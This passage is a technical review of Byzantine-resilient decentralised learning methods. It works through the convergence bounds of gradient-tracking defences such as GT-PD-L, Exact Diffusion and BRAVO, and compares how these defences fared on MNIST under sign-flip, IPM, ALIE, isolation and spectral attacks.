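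The contraction guarantee is so weak because the proof counts only the rounds in which every honest link is open. Between 10 and 16 of the network's 40 links involve the four attackers, which leaves 24 to 30 honest links. If each honest link is open with a probability of only e⁻⁵, the chance that all are open at once is e⁻¹²⁰, or 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³, even with only 24 honest links. Without the tolerance, it would be e⁻¹⁹². Dezhboro and colleagues call the bound a worst-case certificate, not an estimate of performance. But 1 − q also appears in the step-size conditions and, to the fourth power, in the denominator of the error bound, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for this network unless honest links are known to stay open more often.

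The other conditions fail even with perfect mixing. The paper states that α exceeds 1/(2L), so L is above 10 and κ is above 1,000. The limit on αβ is then at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the experiments exceed it by a factor of at least about 38,000. For the weight budget, D₁ is at least 31,000 with 16 honest agents and β = 0.1. Since D₁ also grows with the number of honest agents, a fully connected network with equal weights and a single attacker would need nearly half a million agents to meet the budget for 30 rounds.

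The first Byzantine term in the bound is 13 million, far more than the squared error of an untrained model. At the all-zero starting point, a classifier for ten digits has a loss of ln 10, so strong convexity limits its squared distance from the optimum to 2 ln 10/μ, or about 461. The Byzantine term is some 28,000 times that limit. Even with the full benefit of dropout counted, a Byzantine retention of 0.026 would give an average push of 0.0078 and a term of about 8,800, which is still well above 461. The κ²ζ² term is also above 23 million.

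Dezhboro and colleagues acknowledge that their step size and Byzantine weight exceed the theoretical limits, but say that these limits are sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, and that the method converges in practice for a much wider range of settings. They are right that a method can work outside such limits, and GT-PD-L did train useful classifiers. But because the experiments ran outside the limits, they support the algorithm without testing the theorem, and the theorem cannot explain why the classifiers were good.

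### Why a smaller step size makes the bound worse

A smaller step size raises the first Byzantine term because it weakens the gradient step that corrects false models, but not the false models themselves. If attackers push the average model by ζ in every round along a direction with curvature μ, the distance u from the optimum follows

u(t+1) = (1 − αμ)u(t) + ζ,

and settles at ζ/(αμ). With the experiments' settings this is 600, and halving α raises it to 1,200. False trackers do not have this effect, because their push on the model is also multiplied by α.

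The squared distance of 360,000 is 36 times smaller than the bound, so the constant in the proof is loose, but the error does depend on α and μ. An error of this size need not reduce accuracy. The classifier's predictions depend only on differences between the ten digits' scores, so adding the same vector to the weights of all ten digits changes no prediction. Only the regularisation term, with curvature 0.01, limits movement in that direction. Most of the error would also take thousands of rounds to build up, since 1/(αμ) = 2,000.

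If the radius τ shrank in proportion to α, the first Byzantine term would stay constant. A shrinking radius would suit honest models, because Dezhboro and colleagues' bounds on the long-run distances between them also shrink with α. The bounds for trackers do not, so using the same small radius for both channels would clip honest trackers heavily. Separate radii would avoid this. At α = 0.05 with perfect mixing, the complete-isolation bound on the distance between honest models is about a tenth of the bound for honest trackers. Dividing the model radius by 10 and leaving the tracker radius unchanged would divide the first Byzantine term by 100.

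Dezhboro and colleagues suggest, as future work, a clipping radius that shrinks over time. The clipping rules of He and colleagues and of Gaucher and colleagues already adapt the radius to the distances between models, but each agent chooses its own radius, so the errors between honest agents no longer cancel. A schedule fixed in advance for the whole network would preserve the cancellation. But if the radius shrank faster than the distances between honest agents' models, clipping would slow their convergence and could prevent them from reaching a common model.

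## Which other corrections for noise and unequal data have been made Byzantine-resilient?

GT-PD-L combines a defence against attackers with a correction for unequal data. Other methods combine the two differently, or correct for gradient noise instead. Most of these corrections keep information from earlier rounds, such as a tracker or a table of old gradients, and their resilience depends heavily on whether false messages can get into it.

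### Robust aggregation inside the tracking loop

The most direct approach keeps the gradient-tracking update and replaces both averages with a robust aggregation rule, written Agg here:

xᵢ(t+1) = Agg(xⱼ(t)) − α yᵢ(t)

yᵢ(t+1) = Agg(yⱼ(t)) + gᵢ(t+1) − gᵢ(t).

Dezhboro and colleagues credit a version that uses the median, the trimmed mean and Krum to a 2024 preprint by C. J. Li, but the citation appears to be wrong. The preprint number belongs to a paper on document retrieval, *Recursive Abstractive Processing for Retrieval in Dynamic Datasets* by Chucri, Azouz and Ott (2024), and searches for the cited title find nothing. *High-dimensional M-estimation for Byzantine-robust decentralized learning* by Zhang and Wang (2024) fits the description.

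Zhang and Wang fit statistical models in which most parameters should be zero. They combine gradient tracking and robust aggregation with a proximal step, which moves every parameter towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. When a small fraction of agents is Byzantine, they report linear convergence, meaning that the error shrinks by a fixed factor per round. This rate describes how fast the agents approach their final model, which may differ from the correct one.

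A robust rule can lead to the wrong model even without an attack. Suppose three honest agents, all linked to one another, have the losses ½(x − z)² with z = 0, 3 and 9. The best model is 4. The agents start at zero and use the median for both models and trackers. Agent 2's tracker starts at −3, between the others' 0 and −9, and both its tracker and its model stay in the middle from then on. Every median therefore returns agent 2's value. Agent 2 trains as if it were alone and ends at 3, and the other two converge to the same model, so tracking brings the agents to a common model but not to the best one. With step size α = 1/6, decentralised SGD with the median would leave them at 2.57, 3 and 3.86.

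In this example, the tracking drift rises to 1 and stays there. With noisy gradients, the trackers never fully agree, so the median can add a new error in every round. If the honest trackers have a skewed distribution, the median differs from the mean in the same direction each time, and the drift grows even without an attacker. A leak would limit this drift just as it limits the drift an attacker causes.

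A sparsity penalty of r|x| on each parameter gives some protection, because the proximal step keeps a parameter at zero as long as its tracker is no larger than r. Drift below r therefore does not harm parameters that should be zero, though it still shifts the others. A persistent attack on an unprotected tracker would eventually push the drift above r.

Tracking is harder to defend in directed networks, where an agent may receive messages from a neighbour but be unable to send any back. Doubly stochastic weights are difficult to set up in these networks, so *Push-Pull Gradient Methods for Distributed Optimization in Networks* (2018) uses two matrices, one whose rows sum to one for the models and one whose columns sum to one for the trackers. The second matrix preserves the sum of the trackers, but it lets each sender decide how to divide its tracker among its neighbours, so a receiver can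 no longer limit an attacker's influence by choosing a small weight. Clipping also changes the sum. If an honest agent with tracker 6 keeps 3 and sends 3, and the receiver clips the message to 1.5, the total permanently loses the other 1.5.

*Fast Distributed Optimization over Directed Graphs under Malicious Attacks using Trust* (2024) presents RP3, a defence built on a push-pull method that keeps the shared models inside a feasible set. The set limits the effect of false models, but trackers have no such natural bounds. RP3 also relies on trust information about neighbours. If that information comes from outside the optimisation, it could settle cases that the messages alone leave open, such as the earlier four-agent example. The tracking property still depends on correct starting values for the trackers, so drift can remain if attacks are detected late.

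Momentum does not solve the problem either. A momentum tracker, such as the one Xu and colleagues use for biased gradients, smooths each agent's gradients before tracking them, but false messages enter through the mixing step, which the smoothing does not affect.

### Exact Diffusion and scaled dual ascent

Exact Diffusion, also known as D², removes the bias from unequal data without estimating the average gradient. Each agent keeps a correction uᵢ that adds up its past disagreements with its neighbours. *Removing Data Heterogeneity Influence Enhances Network Topology Dependence of Decentralized SGD* (2021) analyses it in a form equivalent to

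xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ w̄ᵢⱼ (xⱼ(t) − α gⱼ(t)) − uᵢ(t)

uᵢ(t+1) = uᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t+1) − Σⱼ w̄ᵢⱼ xⱼ(t+1),

with uᵢ(0) = 0. The weights w̄ᵢⱼ come from the average of W and the identity matrix. In the language of constrained optimisation, u plays the part of a dual variable, which enforces agreement between the agents.

For the two agents with losses ½x² and (3/2)(x − 4)², the gradients at the best model, x = 3, are 3 and −3. If w̄ is 3/4 for an agent's own message and 1/4 for the other's, the mixed gradients are 1.5 and −1.5. At α = 1/6, they would move the agents by −0.25 and 0.25. The corrections settle at these same values, so subtracting them cancels the moves. Without an attack, the corrections always sum to zero, so the agents can settle only where their average gradient is zero.

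Li, Cao and Song, in *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks*, warn that combining Exact Diffusion directly with robust aggregators can lead to error accumulation. Under the two updates, if an attacker raises the result of aggregation by e in one round, the model rises by e and the correction falls by e. Because the agent subtracts its correction in every round, the model is pushed up by e again in each later round, even if the attacker stops.

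Suppose the loss is again (x − 3)² with α = 1/6, all honest agents start at 3, and attackers push the aggregated models up by 0.3 per round. After 100 rounds of Exact Diffusion, the agents are 88 away from the minimiser. An equally large push moved them about 15 away when applied to the trackers in gradient tracking, and only 0.9 away when applied to the models in decentralised SGD. Exact Diffusion does worse than tracking because tracking multiplies the accumulated error by α before it reaches the model.

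Attackers can apply a constant push of this kind when the clipping radius is fixed. They would have less influence under a rule whose error shrinks as the honest agents' models get closer, but they would keep some because noisy gradients hold those models slightly apart.

Li and colleagues propose scaled dual ascent, which changes the size of the steps that update the dual variable. In its simplest form, an agent would add only a share θ of each disagreement to uᵢ. In the example, setting θ = 0.1 reduces the error after 100 rounds from 88 to 9.6, but it also slows the correction for unequal data. For two agents whose losses both have curvature 1, when every weight in W is 1/2, the remaining disagreement shrinks by about 9% per round instead of 35%. At θ = 0 there is no correction, and the method becomes a form of decentralised SGD, as leaky tracking does at β = 1.

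A constant θ slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it. In the example, ten times as many rounds would bring the error back to about 90. Setting θ proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, would keep the accumulated push bounded, but the correction might then take most of the run to become useful.

Li and colleagues build two methods on this idea, BRED and its momentum variant BRED-M. They analyse the transient time before the effect of the network fades. For spectral gap γ and Byzantine fraction δ, they give a transient time of order γ⁻⁶ for existing Byzantine-resilient methods based on decentralised SGD, and γ⁻² for BRED when δ is small. Attackers add a term of order δ²γ⁻⁶, which BRED-M reduces to δ²γ⁻⁴.

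If the two parts simply add up, a Byzantine fraction of 5% gives the following values, without constants:

| Spectral gap | Existing methods | BRED | BRED-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (line of three) | 729 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,600 | 125 |
| 0.0154 (two groups of ten, one edge) | 7.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 49,000 |

BRED's transient keeps the order γ⁻² only while δ is at most about γ², which is 0.024% in the last row. For BRED-M the limit is about γ, or 1.5%, which one attacker among 65 agents would reach. The gain is greatest in sparse networks, but those are also where the fewest attackers are enough to reduce it.

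The correction itself causes some of the dependence on the network. In *On the Spectral Dependence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Tracking*, Alghunaim, Cai and Sayed (2026) study tracking without attackers, where general bounds contain the inverse cube of the gap. They show that this dependence does occur in one case, with two agents, identical quadratic losses and a very small step, where the long-run disagreement is of order α²σ²/γ³ as the second eigenvalue approaches −1. The tracker adds differences between successive noise samples, which tend to alternate in sign. A pattern with an eigenvalue near −1 also alternates, so the two reinforce each other. Averaging W with the identity, as Exact Diffusion does, avoids this resonance by making all eigenvalues non-negative, but it slows mixing for patterns with positive eigenvalues.

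Gaucher and colleagues also use a dual formulation to design robust methods. Part of its appeal is that the same approach has already produced accelerated and variance-reduced algorithms for settings without attackers.

### Variance reduction

Gradient noise slows training and also helps attackers. Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, note that large noise makes honest gradients differ widely, which lets Byzantine agents hide among them. Peng et al. therefore reduce the noise in honest gradients before messages are filtered.

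Their first method, BRAVO-SAGA, keeps a table at each agent with the latest gradient for every one of its data samples. When the agent draws sample k, it uses

gᵢ = (new gradient of sample k) − (stored gradient of sample k) + (average of all stored gradients).

Suppose an agent has three samples with losses ½(x − d)², where d = 0, 3 and 9, and its model is 4. The sample gradients are 4, 1 and −5. Their mean is zero because 4 minimises the average loss, but their standard deviation is 3.74. If the agent computed the stored gradients at models 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the corrected gradients are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The remaining noise depends on how much the model has moved since the agent last used each sample, and it vanishes as the model converges.

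This matters for ALIE, whose shift is a multiple of the honest standard deviation. If noise were the only difference between honest gradients, a multiplier of 0.16 would give a shift of 0.60 before the correction and 0.013 after it. But the correction does not remove differences caused by agents' unequal data, and an attacker could still hide within those.

The table holds only the agent's own gradients, so a false message cannot enter it directly. An attacker can influence the model at which the agent computes its gradients, but each fresh gradient is correct for that model. Errors do not build up as they do in a tracker or in the corrections of Exact Diffusion. The drawback is memory use, since a table for 10,000 samples takes 40 gigabytes when the model has a million parameters at four bytes each. BRAVO-LSVRG avoids the table by storing one older model and recomputing the full gradient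 at that model with probability 1/J in each round, where J is the number of samples.

Peng and colleagues do not average models. They penalise the difference between each pair of honest neighbours, which leads to the update

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − α [gᵢ(t) + c Σⱼ sign(xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t))],

where the sum covers all neighbours, the sign applies to each parameter separately, and c sets the strength of the penalty. A neighbour can move a parameter by at most αc per round, however extreme its message. Unlike the push that a fixed clipping radius allows, this one shrinks with the step size, so a smaller α does not make false models more harmful.

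The difficulty is choosing c. Suppose four honest agents hear one another, two with the loss ½x² and two with (3/2)(x − 4)², so the best model is 3. All four also hear an attacker that always sends a very low value. With exact gradients, the updates balance at these models for the two kinds of agent:

| Penalty c | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3.33 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
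| 4 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

With a weak penalty, the agents can stay apart because their data are unequal. Strengthening the penalty makes them agree but increases the attacker's influence by the same factor. The smallest c that gives the right answer without an attack is 1.5, and it would be larger if the agents' gradients at x = 3 differed more. Variance reduction does not change this trade-off or the smallest c.

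Variance reduction changes the trade-off between speed and final error. An earlier method, DRSA, uses the same update with ordinary stochastic gradients. With a constant step it converges linearly to an error that depends on gradient noise, while a shrinking step gives a smaller error but slower convergence. Peng and colleagues demonstrate the effect of noise with four fully connected agents, one of them Byzantine and sending random values with a standard deviation of 100. Each honest agent has 10,000 samples from the same distribution, and DRSA's final error falls as the agents use larger batches. BRAVO-SAGA and BRAVO-LSVRG converge linearly with a constant step to an error that does not depend on gradient noise. Peng and colleagues also show that this error has the best possible order for subgradient methods that use this penalty, though other kinds of methods could still do better.

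ClippedGossip reduces noise with momentum, in which each agent replaces its gradient with a running average of its past ones. This requires only one extra vector per agent. But momentum does not remove the differences caused by unequal data. If agents 1 and 2 from the earlier example rest at x = 3, their gradients are always 3 and −3, and so are their running averages. *On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization* (2025) proves that classical momentum does not eliminate the effect of heterogeneity in federated learning when clients take part in a fixed cycle.

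### Fast convergence to a neighbourhood

A method can also leave the bias in place and aim only to get near the right model quickly. Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram prove that a family of methods that includes BRIDGE converges to near the right model at a geometric (also called linear) rate.

A simple version of the argument shows what such a guarantee needs. Let x̃ᵢ be the model that agent i gets from its robust rule, and let the agent then take an exact gradient step:

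xᵢ(t+1) = x̃ᵢ(t) − α ∇fᵢ(x̃ᵢ(t)).

The assumption that does the work is that the rule never puts an agent farther from the best model x* than the farthest honest model was. Let D(t) be that largest distance and G the length of the largest honest gradient at x*. If every honest loss is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth, and α is at most 1/L, a gradient step brings any two points closer by a factor of at least 1 − αμ. Hence

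D(t+1) ≤ (1 − αμ) D(t) + αG,

and the distance eventually falls to G/μ or less.

For honest agents with the losses ½x² and (3/2)(x − 4)², this radius is 3. Neither a smaller step nor fewer attackers reduces it, because the argument is made one agent at a time and does not rely on honest gradients cancelling on average. The radius is zero only if all honest agents have the same minimiser. Dezhboro and colleagues note that the size of the region in Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram's guarantee depends on heterogeneity.

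With one parameter, trimming satisfies the assumption, since the result always lies between honest values. With several parameters, coordinate-wise rules can violate it. Suppose x* is (0, 0), two honest agents hold (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attacker sends (1, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as far from x* as either honest model. With d parameters the factor can reach √d, and the gradient step makes up for it only if

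κ < √d/(√d − 1).

The limit is 3.4 for two parameters and 1.001 for a million, so this simple argument works for large models only with a rule that measures distance between whole vectors, or with a tighter analysis of coordinate-wise rules.

Robust aggregation leaves a bias that does not vanish, so *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) proposes identifying the Byzantine agents statistically. If the honest agents identified every attacker correctly, they could return to ordinary averaging and use any of the corrections above. This can work when honest data are similar enough for an attacker to stand out, but not in the four-agent example.

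### Which source of error does each method remove?

With unequal data, none of these methods removes Byzantine bias completely. They differ more in how they treat the other two sources of error.

| Method | Sampling noise | Heterogeneity without an attack | Byzantine bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust rules inside tracking, as in Zhang and Wang | Remains | Removed only if the rule preserves the honest mean | Can build up in the trackers |
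| GT-PD-L (Dezhboro and colleagues) | Remains | Reduced, less so with a large leak | Bounded by the clipping radius and the leak |
| BRED and BRED-M (Li and colleagues) | Falls as the number of agents grows | Corrected, more slowly with smaller dual steps | Builds up more slowly than in plain Exact Diffusion |
| BRAVO-SAGA and BRAVO-LSVRG (Peng and colleagues) | Removed | Removed if the penalty is strong enough | Bounded, but grows with the penalty |
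| ClippedGossip with momentum (He and colleagues) | Vanishes in the limit | Vanishes in the limit | Bounded, and grows with heterogeneity |
| Robust rules with exact gradients (Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram) | Absent by assumption | Remains in the guarantee | Confined to a neighbourhood set by heterogeneity |

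## What have experiments found under each attack?

Experiments can show how a defence performs where its proof guarantees nothing, but only against the attacks that the researchers try. Dezhboro and colleagues test gradient tracking under sign-flip, inner-product manipulation (IPM) and ALIE. Two studies of decentralised SGD help to show whether the same kinds of defence do well elsewhere. Gaucher and colleagues published theirs in 2025, while the tests by Wu and colleagues date from 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. All three use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but differ in most other respects:

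| | Dezhboro and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Gaucher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 honest, 4 Byzantine | 10 honest, 2 Byzantine in the main tests | Two linked groups of 13 honest agents, plus attackers |
| Division of data | Dirichlet, parameter 0.5 | Equal, or one digit per agent | Dirichlet, parameter 1 |
| Training method | Gradient tracking | Decentralised SGD | Decentralised SGD with momentum |
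| Step size | Constant, 0.05 | 0.9/√(k + 1) in round k | Depends on the test |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 | Depends on the test |
| Result | Test accuracy after 30 epochs | Average test accuracy and disagreement | Training loss after 300 steps |

A Dirichlet split divides the images of each digit randomly among the agents, and a smaller parameter makes the shares more uneven. Giving each agent a single digit makes the data as unequal as possible. Because of these differences, accuracies from different studies are hardly comparable, so the comparisons below are only between methods in the same study.

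Dezhboro and colleagues train a linear softmax classifier, which gives each digit a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. They compare their two methods with unprotected gradient tracking and with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The last two rows show how often agents kept a link open, on average:

| | Sign-flip | IPM | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-PD-L (with leak) | 86.9% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
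| GT-PD (no leak) | 86.5% | 84.2% | 5.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Links to Byzantine agents | 0.026 | below 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Links between honest agents | 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.21 |

The trimmed mean's 84.0% under ALIE follows from the reported gap of 4.3 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also train a softmax classifier, and compare more rules. These are their accuracies, in per cent, with one digit per agent on a network that they call the two-castle graph:

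| Rule | No attack | Sign-flip | ALIE | Copying | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted mean | 91.7 | 49.0 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 10.0 |
| Self-centred clipping | 91.7 | 49.0 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| Iterative outlier scissor (IOS) | 91.7 | 91.7 | 82.8 | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 77.6 | 74.6 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 33.4 |
| Geometric median | 89.3 | 8.4 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 10.0 |
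| Krum | 17.5 | 10.1 | 82.6 | 29.2 | 19.7 |
| DRSA | 81.6 | 11.4 | 61.4 | 86.1 | 78.9 |

Wu and colleagues also test FABA, which works like IOS but uses unweighted averages. The two rules are equivalent on this network, yet their accuracies differ by up to 0.08 points. Differences of that size between other rules could therefore be due to chance.

### Sign-flip

Both versions of GT-PD beat the trimmed mean by about four points under sign-flip. The leak makes little difference, probably because few false messages get through and the attack fades as the trackers shrink. For an agent with one Byzantine and three honest neighbours, dropout reduces the attacker's share of the messages the agent uses from 25% to about 6%. But dropout also blocks most honest messages. At a retention of 0.13, an agent with four honest neighbours uses about one of their messages every two rounds.

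Clipping did much worse in Wu and colleagues' tests, where the attackers negated the average model of each victim's honest neighbours. With one digit per agent, self-centred clipping and the plain mean both ended at 48.99%, so clipping seems to have made no difference.

A one-parameter example shows how this can happen. Suppose the honest agents share the loss ½(x − 3)², attackers have a weight of 0.2, and the clipping radius is 0.3, as in Wu and colleagues' test. The attackers can push the model towards zero by at most 0.06 per round, while a gradient step near zero moves it back by 3α. With Wu and colleagues' step sizes, α falls below 0.02 after about 2,000 rounds, so the gradient step can no longer offset the attackers' push and the model moves towards zero. Once the model is small enough, the false message, which is its negative, falls within the clipping radius and clipping leaves it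 unchanged.

GT-PD keeps its step size constant, but that alone would not solve the problem in this example. With its settings, the attackers could push the model by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 per round, twice the gradient's pull of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Dropout, with a retention of 0.026, reduces the average push to 0.0078, and the model settles about 0.16 from the right answer. Dezhboro and colleagues emphasise clipping in explaining their sign-flip result, but dropout may have mattered more if their attackers negated the models.

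IOS reached 91.7%, as high as without an attack. It can remove a negated model entirely, because such a model is far from the honest models unless the honest models are close to zero. The geometric median fell to 8.4%, although the honest agents' disagreement measure was only 5 × 10⁻⁷. The honest agents had agreed almost perfectly on a useless model, so a small consensus error does not mean that a defence has worked.

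With equal data, IOS again scored 91.7%. The median, geometric median and trimmed mean scored 86% to 87%, below the 90.2% that honest agents reached without any communication.

### Inner-product manipulation

Under IPM, GT-PD-L is 2.1 points ahead of the trimmed mean, but GT-PD, which uses clipping and dropout without the leak, is 0.4 points behind it.

Under IPM, the gap between GT-PD and GT-PD-L is 2.5 points, compared with 0.4 under sign-flip, although fewer IPM messages get through. Dezhboro and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that enter during transient phases and then accumulate. This is plausible because every link is open in the first round, when attackers could add up to 0.3 to the average tracker. That is as much as they could add in 250 later rounds at a retention of 0.004, and without a leak the error would never fade. But sign-flip attackers have the same opportunity,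 so first-round errors do not explain why IPM does more harm.

The trust score penalises a negated vector most when it is about as long as the receiver's own. This could explain why the reported retention figures show it stopping IPM more reliably than sign-flip, which sends larger messages. The explanation would hold if the IPM attackers scaled their vectors by a factor near 1 and the sign-flip attackers used a much larger one.

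For decentralised SGD, the evidence on IPM depends partly on which attacks count as IPM. Wu and colleagues describe their sign-flip attack as a form of IPM, so the failure of clipping in their tests could also be reported here. Dezhboro and colleagues tested IPM against a defence that used a trust score as well as clipping, which may be why the results differ.

### Retention figures that do not fit the settings

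As noted earlier, the average retention below 0.004 under IPM is lower than the minimum of 0.0067 that Dezhboro and colleagues' stated settings allow.

One explanation is that the experiments used no tolerance, as in one version of the paper. The minimum would then be e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. An average below 0.004 would require an average trust score above 5.5 out of 8, which two negated channels could produce. Dezhboro and colleagues also remark that a rule without a tolerance gives honest retention of 0.13 to 0.21, although they state a tolerance of 3 for the same experiments.

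Another possibility is that the reported figure is based on how often links were actually open, not on the average of their probabilities. If there were 16 links between honest and Byzantine agents, each with the minimum probability of 0.0067, about three openings would be expected over 30 rounds. One opening or none would give an average below 0.004, and the chance of this is about one in six. However, the figure was below 0.004 for both GT-PD and GT-PD-L, and the chance of that in two independent runs is only about 3%.

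The length of the experiment also matters. If an epoch is a full pass through an agent's data, 30 epochs contain several hundred rounds, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If an epoch is a single round, the averages must leave out the first round, because every link is open then, and that alone would raise a 30-round average to at least 0.033, above the figures for both sign-flip and IPM.

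Readers cannot tell from the published figures which explanation is right. The IPM attackers have almost no influence at either retention level, but a tolerance of 3 could keep most of the honest agents' links open. Repeating the experiment with the stated settings may therefore give different accuracies from those in the table.

### A Little Is Enough

The results under ALIE are the strongest evidence that the leak helps. GT-PD ends at 5.9% accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing, while GT-PD-L reaches 88.3%. The two methods differ only in the leak, so GT-PD's collapse is consistent with the build-up of tracking drift described earlier.

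Under ALIE, the trust score increases the attackers' share of the messages that agents use. ALIE messages are so close to the honest mean that agents keep links to attackers more often than links to honest agents. For an agent with one Byzantine and three honest neighbours, dropout raises the attacker's share from 25% to about 34%.

Dezhboro and colleagues conclude that GT-PD-L's resilience to ALIE comes entirely from clipping and the leak. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because dropout still blocks two thirds of the attackers' messages. They would need a run with clipping and the leak but no dropout to separate the effects.

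GT-PD-L does better under ALIE than under either of the more obvious attacks, possibly because honest agents keep more of one another's messages. The false messages may also help the agents agree, since each is close to the honest mean, while the leak limits the harm from their shift from that mean.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same attack reduced the plain mean's accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.1%, even though each agent had data for only one digit. This is unsurprising if Wu and colleagues applied the standard ALIE formula to the whole network. With two attackers among 12 agents, the formula gives a multiplier of zero, so the attackers would send the honest mean.

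Such a message can still damage a rule that discards outliers. Suppose an agent holds 0, its honest neighbours hold 1, 2 and 9, and the attacker sends the mean of these four values, 3. The plain average of all five values is also 3. IOS discards the honest 9, because it is farthest from the average, keeps the attacker's 3, and ends at 1.5.

IOS fell to 82.8% accuracy under ALIE, and FABA, Krum and the median all ended between 82% and 83%. Each digit makes up roughly a tenth of the test images, so accuracy would be about this low if the agents misclassified every image of one of the ten digits, but the accuracies alone cannot establish that they did.

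Krum's accuracy rose from 17.5% without an attack to 82.6% under ALIE. Krum normally selects a single agent's model, which is a poor choice when each agent has seen only one digit. Under ALIE it can select the attackers' message, which is close to the average of many agents' models. We can infer little about a rule's resilience from an attack that raises its accuracy.

With equal data, ALIE hardly affected any rule. All but one scored between 91.4% and 91.7%, and the exception, which weights neighbours by similarity, had scored only 76.4% without an attack. These results therefore do not show which rules defend better against ALIE.

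The next table compares clipping with trimming. Each figure is the accuracy of a clipping method minus that of the trimmed mean in the same test, in percentage points:

| Clipping method and test | Sign-flip | ALIE |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred clipping, equal data (Wu and colleagues) | −50.4 | +0.1 |
| Self-centred clipping, one digit per agent (Wu and colleagues) | −23.0 | +13.3 |
| GT-PD (Dezhboro and colleagues) | +3.9 | −78.1 |
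| GT-PD-L (Dezhboro and colleagues) | +4.3 | +4.3 |

Under sign-flip, clipping performs worse than trimming in one study and better in the other, where it is combined with dropout. Under ALIE, clipping does at least as well as trimming unless errors can accumulate in a tracker. GT-PD-L's 4.3-point lead under ALIE is no larger than its lead under sign-flip, although Dezhboro and colleagues present it in their abstract as an advantage against stealth attacks.

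### Copying, isolation and spectral attacks

In Wu and colleagues' copying attack, a Byzantine agent sends each victim the model of one of that victim's honest neighbours, chosen at random. The plain mean and clipping stayed at 91.7% accuracy, while IOS fell to 88.8% and the trimmed mean to 87.2%. As under ALIE, the false messages lie within the range of honest messages, so rules that discard messages are likely to discard honest ones. An attacker that always copied the same agent might do more harm to the plain mean, because the resulting bias would not average out.

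Isolation is the dissensus attack at the strength that cancels the influence of honest neighbours. When each agent had data for only one digit, isolation reduced the plain mean's accuracy to 10%, the same as training without communication. With equal data, the plain mean still reached 90.3% because each agent could learn all ten digits alone. Tests of isolation are therefore informative mainly when agents have unequal data.

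IOS did best under the isolation attack, at 91.6%. Self-centred clipping reached 86.1%, and the trimmed mean only 58.5%. Wu and colleagues explain that trimming discards at least as many honest messages as Byzantine ones, which can cut an agent off from its honest neighbours, the same effect the attack aims for.

The order of IOS and clipping stayed the same on a second network, the octopus graph, where agents have unequal numbers of neighbours:

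| Rule | Sign-flip | Isolation | Copying | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOS | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Self-centred clipping | 32.2% | 67.8% | 90.2% | 90.1% |

On both networks, IOS does better when false messages are far from the honest ones, and clipping does better when they are close. Clipping's advantage is much smaller on the octopus graph, at 0.6 points under ALIE compared with 8.3 on the two-castle graph. Wu and colleagues state that IOS outperforms all the other rules, but their results under copying and ALIE contradict this.

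Gaucher and colleagues show that a defence can withstand isolation and still fail against a better-planned attempt to divide the network. They compare IOS and ClippedGossip with two rules of their own. One is the practical clipping rule that sets its radius from the received messages, and the other discards the largest differences between an agent's model and its neighbours' models. They run ClippedGossip with the adaptive radius, so their results do not apply to the constant radius that failed under sign-flip in Wu and colleagues' tests.

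Each honest agent in their network is linked to every other agent in its own group and to eight agents in the other group. The network's algebraic connectivity is 16 when every link has weight 1. By their theory, the practical clipping rule is safe when each honest agent has fewer than four Byzantine neighbours, and no rule can have a general guarantee when each has eight or more.

The spectral attack, which pushes the two groups apart, disrupted IOS, ClippedGossip and the discarding rule more than dissensus or ALIE did. The practical clipping rule was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues suggest that the connections between agents were the main limit in this test, because the digits are easy to learn. This would explain why an attack aimed at the weakest part of the network was effective.

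The number of attackers can also change a result. Wu and colleagues varied it for IOS on random networks of 20 honest agents, where each pair of agents had a 70% chance of being linked and the data were again unequal. IOS performed well with up to six Byzantine agents (23% of the network), but its performance deteriorated with seven or more. Six is far more than its proof allows, but the test covers only well-connected networks.

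## What makes a comparison between defences fair?

Accuracy under attack depends on both the attack and the defence. The ALIE attack ruined GT-PD but did little harm to GT-PD-L, which scored higher under ALIE than under sign-flip or IPM. An attacker facing GT-PD-L would therefore have chosen a different attack. A fair comparison tests each defence against the attacks that hurt it most, after the same preparation and on the same network.

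### Tune the attack to each defence

With a fixed attack strength, the ranking of defences can depend on which strength the researchers picked. Take the earlier agent with the value 2, whose honest neighbours hold 0, 1 and 3 and whose fifth message comes from an attacker. The table shows how far each rule ends from the honest mean of 1.5:

| False value | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Discard the farthest |
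|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Worst for each rule | No limit | 0.50 | Almost 1 |

The last of these rules would rank first in a study that used only the value 10, but last in one that used only 3.9. If the attacker searches for a value separately against each rule, the trimmed mean ranks first. Rankings also depend on the values chosen for the factor ε in IPM and the multiplier z in ALIE.

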